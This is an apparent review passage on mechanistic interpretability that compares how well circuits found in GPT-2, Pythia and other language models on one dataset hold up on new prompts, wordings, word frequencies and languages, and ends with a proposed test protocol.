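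Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no properties takes at least 1,024 prompts. Changing one property at a time from a common starting prompt takes only 11, including the starting prompt, but it can miss joint effects. If a component is active only when two properties are both present, and the starting prompt has neither, no single change will activate it.

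## Whether circuits found on one dataset hold on other inputs

No discovery dataset covers every input a network will receive, so researchers need to know whether a circuit still holds on other inputs. It can hold in three senses: a new search on those inputs returns the same graph, the old graph still reproduces the network's behaviour, or the network still computes its answer in the same way. A circuit can hold in one sense but not another, because two searches can return different graphs for the same computation, and the same set of attention heads can carry out two different computations.

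Nearly all the evidence comes from circuits that researchers found by intervening on a network or estimating an intervention's effects. Only some of this evidence applies to correlation graphs.

### Tracing each prompt separately

A circuit search that averages over a dataset can't show whether the network processes every prompt the same way. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt using ACC++, a method for working out why each attention head attended where it did.

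A head's attention score for two tokens depends on their vectors, x and y, and on a fixed matrix of weights. ACC++ splits that matrix into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each pair with a strength σₖ, so that

score = Σₖ (x · uₖ) × σₖ × (vₖ · y)

Each vector is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so the score splits further into one contribution for each component and direction. Franco and colleagues use the term "signal" for what a component writes along one of these directions. ACC++ removes signals in order of their estimated effect on the attention weight, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges. The method starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backward through the heads that sent them signals.

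ACC++ needs only one ordinary pass through the network, with no altered prompt. It calculates the effect of a removal only within one head's attention formula, so an edge explains why the head attended to a token, but not necessarily why the network gave its answer. ACC++ also doesn't trace causes back through MLPs, so it can show that an MLP sent a signal but not what caused the MLP to send it.

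Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders, so the right answer was the first name in some prompts and the second in others. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters by wording. A researcher who balanced only the name order, based on the GPT-2 result, could therefore miss the differences in wording that matter most in Pythia.

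The two GPT-2 clusters share many components, including the name mover head 9.9. But when the researchers compared a typical circuit from each cluster, the signals that guided this head's attention pointed in partly opposite directions. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark to find it. The mark doesn't help when the right name comes first, and the head relies on vaguer cues about repeated or mirrored structure. These details are tentative because a language model wrote the signal descriptions, and only 63% of the GPT-2 signals had a description that fit better than chance.

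The clusters are good evidence of a systematic difference, since random noise wouldn't group circuits by name order, but they are weaker evidence that the difference affects the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that Franco's team didn't test whether circuits found on one type of prompt also work on another.

The same pattern appeared across languages. In the multilingual model mGPT, IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used largely the same components, but often with different signals between them. The circuits grouped first by name order, then by language. Circuits also tended to be more alike for more closely related languages, with a correlation of 0.83 between circuit distance and a measure of syntactic distance. This correlation rests on only six language pairs, and Franco and colleagues call it suggestive.

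### Single questions and whole tasks

*Query Circuits* uses EAP-ig to compare circuits for single prompts with a circuit for the whole task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the two kinds of circuit had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.3, and 30 to 50% of the edges in a single-prompt circuit also appeared in the task circuit.

For one randomly chosen prompt, the paper compares seven circuits of 500 edges each: the task circuit, the prompt's own circuit, and circuits from five other IOI prompts. All seven share 66 edges, which is only 13% of each circuit, although seven random sets of 500 from the network's 32,491 edges would almost certainly share none.

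Much of the remaining difference may be noise. With 1,000 edges, circuits found from a single prompt recovered on average less than half of the network's performance on that prompt, while the task circuit recovered about 65% of the performance over the whole dataset. The paper's explanation is that some edges get high scores by accident on any one prompt, and averaging over many prompts reduces this effect. In the seven-circuit comparison, another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the prompt's own, so the search on that prompt probably missed them.

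To get better circuits for single questions, the paper searches for one circuit on the question and one on each of nine paraphrases, runs all ten on the original question, and keeps the one that comes closest to the full network. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits chosen this way needed 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, to reach an average faithfulness of 0.6 (on a version of the measure that also penalises overshooting). An ordinary search needed about 200,000 edges. Picking the best of ten random circuits with 5,000 edges gave only about 0.2, so the selection step alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the paper selects and scores each circuit on the same question, so a good score doesn't show that the circuit would work on any other question, or even on a paraphrase.

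### Different graphs for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is the best evidence that a network can compute an answer in the same way even when the circuits found on different inputs differ. In its copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word and ten distracting words. It then sees the first five again and has to produce the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and drew all the words in a prompt from one band. A fifth set of prompts mixed the bands. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so the task is unlikely to explain any difference between the circuits.

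They drew three samples of prompts for each set and ran ACDC on each sample in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the table below, overlap is Jaccard similarity. The fourth column gives the performance of the edges shared by all five sets' circuits, as a share of the full circuit's performance. For the last column, they added the edges found in only one set's circuit to the shared edges, then divided the average accuracy gain on the other sets by the gain on that circuit's own set.

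| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Edges shared by all five | Gain elsewhere / gain on own set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from two samples of the same band, so most of the apparent difference between rare and common words is variation that would appear between any two searches. Without the repeated samples, a researcher could easily have mistaken an overlap of 0.37 for proof of two mechanisms.

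The edges shared by all five sets performed badly in the larger models, but edges found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70M parameters. Interchangeable routes for the same information would explain this difference, because each search would keep some routes and drop others, leaving few edges found by all five. The last column supports this explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, edges that seemed specific to one set raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by one point.

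A single circuit could still fail on new words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits found on the common bands scored 71.7% on the rare ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges that the common-word circuits used. Someone who searched only on common words would have found a circuit that failed on more than a quarter of the rare-word prompts. They also could not have built the core that works everywhere, because that requires circuits from several sets.

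The researchers tested whether the computation is the same by replacing the residual stream at the last token of one prompt with the residual stream from a second prompt. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they report the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. The residual stream probably already contains the answer by then, so the swap would succeed even if the network had computed the answers to the two prompts in different ways.

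The researchers also trained small transformers on a task that needs two mechanisms. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, ablating the later attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating the later MLPs damaged only recall from the table. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and adding the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in a small model where the mechanisms are this separate.

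The main result also held for subject-verb agreement, where edges found in at least three of five circuits recovered, on average, 99.6% or more of the circuits' accuracy in each model. Varying word frequency is a mild change, however. Changing the name order in IOI prompts alters how the words relate to each other, and the signals inside GPT-2 also changed.

### A stable graph that stops working

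In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit that distinguishes living agents from inanimate causes. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should favour nouns such as "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", nouns such as "storm". They scored each model by the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. They then used EAP-ig to find circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

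Repeating the search on three different samples of 500 prompt pairs produced circuits with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. This is unusually stable for circuit research, but all the samples came from one sentence template and one set of vocabulary lists, so the check measures little besides sampling error.

Punzo and colleagues then tested the original circuits on new prompts such as "Amanda was respected by some" from BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests. They also replaced the common nouns with names of people and things. The table gives the circuit's accuracy, with the full network's in brackets.

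| Model | New prompts, same nouns | Same prompts, names | New prompts, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 95% (85%) | 69% (100%) | 5% (86%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91% (89%) | 89% (100%) | 17% (94%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% (92%) | 83% (100%) | 47% (84%) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 33% (84%) | 79% (100%) | 52% (94%) |

The circuits usually worked when either the prompts or the nouns were new but not when both were, although the full networks still did well. With both changes, GPT-2's circuit scored 5%, which means it nearly always ranked the wrong kind of name higher rather than choosing at random. Qwen's circuit failed on new prompts even with the old nouns. It was also by far the smallest, with 1.7% of the network's edges compared with 7 to 13% for the others, and may have left out connections that weren't necessary for the original prompts.

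A new search with names in place of the nouns found circuits with accuracies of 92 to 96% and a Jaccard similarity of 0.4 to 0.7 with the originals. Overlap in this range accompanied almost complete transfer in the copying task, but a clear loss of accuracy in three of the four models here. Overlap therefore doesn't predict whether a circuit will work on new inputs, so researchers have to test the circuit on them.

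*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2024 study by Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso in which even the IOI circuit that Wang's team traced by hand failed systematically on some ordinary types of input.

### Many circuits for one task

A search can return a different circuit even when neither the network nor the data has changed. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) reran ACDC on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer. This order doesn't affect what the network computes. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

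After finding one circuit, they deliberately looked for a different one by searching again with a penalty on every edge the first had used. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each answered every IOI prompt correctly while all other edges were set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the actual overlap was roughly double that, despite the penalty.

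Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 of these circuits, but the model answered over 90% of the prompts correctly using those edges alone. This suggests that the task has a common core, although Chen's team concludes that it doesn't. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is a strict test. If each search independently had an 80% chance of finding a particular edge, that edge would have only a 1.2% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits.

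The researchers reduced the 11 edges to three, which still gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. These edges run from the prompt to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7 (the input that determines what the head copies), and from the head to the output. Nothing from the prompt reaches the head's queries or keys, so the head has to spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. Wang's team had classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. With even attention, it would lower the repeated name's score twice and the other name's once, leaving the other name, which is the right answer, with the higher score. If the three-edge circuit works this way, it in effect counts how often each name appears. In the intact network, the same head attends mostly to the right name and makes it less likely, so a circuit that works in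 isolation may not be one that the network uses.

None of the three edges is essential, since removing any one of them from the full network left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% for the usual mixture of name orders, but they did find good circuits for each order separately. The edges seemed indispensable only because the dataset combined two kinds of prompt, which fits the split by name order that ACC++ found in the same network.

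Some of the variety comes from a lenient test, which an IOI circuit passes if it scores the right name above the wrong one, whatever else it does to the output. With another search method, edge pruning, the least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.06 when they only had to favour the right answer, and 0.34 when they had to match the network's whole output distribution. Fewer circuits pass stricter tests, but still more than one.

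Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that alternative circuits must exist. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 edges out of 100. If the edges' contributions to the answer are roughly additive, many of these choices must have nearly the same total, and a small difference won't change the answer if the correct answer scores far enough above the others. This shows that different circuits can give the same output, but not that the network relies on all of them.

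Méloux and colleagues searched every possible circuit in a tiny XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, probably because the tasks had to share the same few neurons. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they might allow fewer explanations than their size suggests, but nobody can list all their circuits to check.

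Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any circuit that lets them do so. But finding a different graph on new inputs isn't enough to show that the network has switched to another mechanism, because the search could have returned that graph on the old inputs too.

The animacy study and the work by Chen's team are both consistent with a few connections being hard to replace and many being interchangeable, although their results seem to conflict. When Punzo and colleagues deleted a model's circuit and searched the rest of the network, the best replacement had a faithfulness of less than 0.001. Deleting only the 20 highest-ranked edges was nearly as damaging. Chen's team discouraged reusing edges but didn't forbid it, and their search also struggled on mixed IOI prompts once they barred three particular edges.

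### What carries over to correlation graphs

When two routes can substitute for each other, ACDC may keep either one. A correlation search keeps both if they are active on the same inputs, because both score highly. Correlation graphs should therefore be larger than ACDC's circuits and show less of this kind of variation, but an edge that appears in every graph may still be unnecessary to the network.

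Correlations also depend on the range and mixture of inputs, so a change in the correlation graph is even weaker evidence than a change in an ACDC circuit that the mechanism has changed.

An unchanged graph is also weak evidence that the circuit is the same. Some correlation methods reduce each head to a single number per prompt, such as its largest attention weight. Head 9.9 could have a similar value for both name orders even if different signals determined where it attended. Graphs of SAE features are more likely to show the difference if the researcher builds a separate graph for each name order, so that opposite effects don't cancel.

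To test whether a correlation graph reproduces a behaviour on new inputs, a researcher has to ablate everything outside it, and the result depends on what counts as outside. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested the edges shared by all five sets, once by keeping only those edges and once by keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one of them. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher in the second test, depending on the model. O'Neill and Bui tested their circuits by keeping whole heads, which makes the test easier to pass, so even a pass on new prompts would provide no evidence about the links between the heads.

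Like the attention patterns that Kaufmann's team studied, a correlation may predict behaviour on new inputs without being part of a circuit on those inputs. However, CorrSteer's features mostly did worse outside the benchmark used to select them.

### One circuit per dataset or one per prompt

Finding a separate circuit for each prompt can reveal unexpected groups, such as the wording clusters in Pythia-160M. But these circuits are noisier, and a researcher with 1,000 of them still has to work out which differences matter. A single circuit for the whole dataset averages out this noise, but it may combine two mechanisms into a graph that doesn't describe either one correctly.

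The choice used to depend mostly on computation. The times below come from different models and hardware, so only the large differences mean anything.

| Method | What it produced | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One circuit per dataset, Pythia models | About 10 GPU-hours (736 for 75 circuits) |
| ACDC | One circuit for one prompt, GPT-2 large | About 5 hours |
| EAP or EAP-ig | One circuit for one prompt, GPT-2 large | Under 10 seconds |
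| EAP-ig, best of ten | One circuit for one question, Llama-3.2-1B | 132 seconds |
| ACC++ | One circuit for one prompt | One forward pass, plus the attention calculations |

At these rates, tracing 1,000 prompts separately would take ACDC about seven months on one GPU, the best-of-ten method a day and a half, and plain EAP less than three hours.

Correlation works poorly on single prompts because the only variation within a prompt is between tokens. If two unrelated features are each active on one random token of a 12-token prompt, they have a 1 in 12 chance of correlating perfectly. With hundreds of active features, a graph built from one prompt would contain many of these chance links. Pooling prompts solves that problem but brings back the risk of mixing mechanisms.

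The two approaches work well together. A researcher could trace a few hundred prompts separately with a fast method, cluster the resulting circuits, and then compute correlations within each cluster. This would group prompts by their measured circuits rather than by a guess about which ones belong together.

### A test on new inputs

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) using English prompts in which the correct name comes second. To claim that the circuit holds more generally, they should say in advance which other inputs it ought to cover, such as prompts with the reverse name order, new wordings, rare names or French text, and keep those prompts out of the search. They should also check that the full network can do the task on each new set, since errors the network also makes don't count against the circuit.

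The main test is to run the circuit on each new set without changing it, keep only its own edges, and measure how closely it follows the full network. Accuracy alone is too lenient, as the three-edge circuit shows. The result needs several comparisons:

- A random circuit of the same size shows how much any set of edges would recover.
- A circuit for an unrelated task shows how much comes from components that every task needs.
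- A new circuit found on the new inputs shows how much a search could have recovered there.

If the old circuit does about as well on the new inputs as the new circuit, it transfers, even if the two overlap little. If it does much worse, the researcher can add the edges that only the new circuit has and test the combined circuit on both sets of inputs. The first search probably just missed any edges that help equally on both sets, while edges that help only on the new inputs are evidence of a separate mechanism. Each search should use at least three independent samples, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.

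To show that a model does the same computation on two kinds of prompt, a researcher has to intervene partway through that computation. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they could take the signal that determines where head 9.9 attends in a prompt with one name order and insert it into a prompt with the other. If the head still attends to the right name, the signals are interchangeable between the two kinds of prompt. ACC++'s results suggest that in GPT-2 small the head often wouldn't. The swap has to come before the network has computed its answer, because a later swap would succeed whatever the mechanism.
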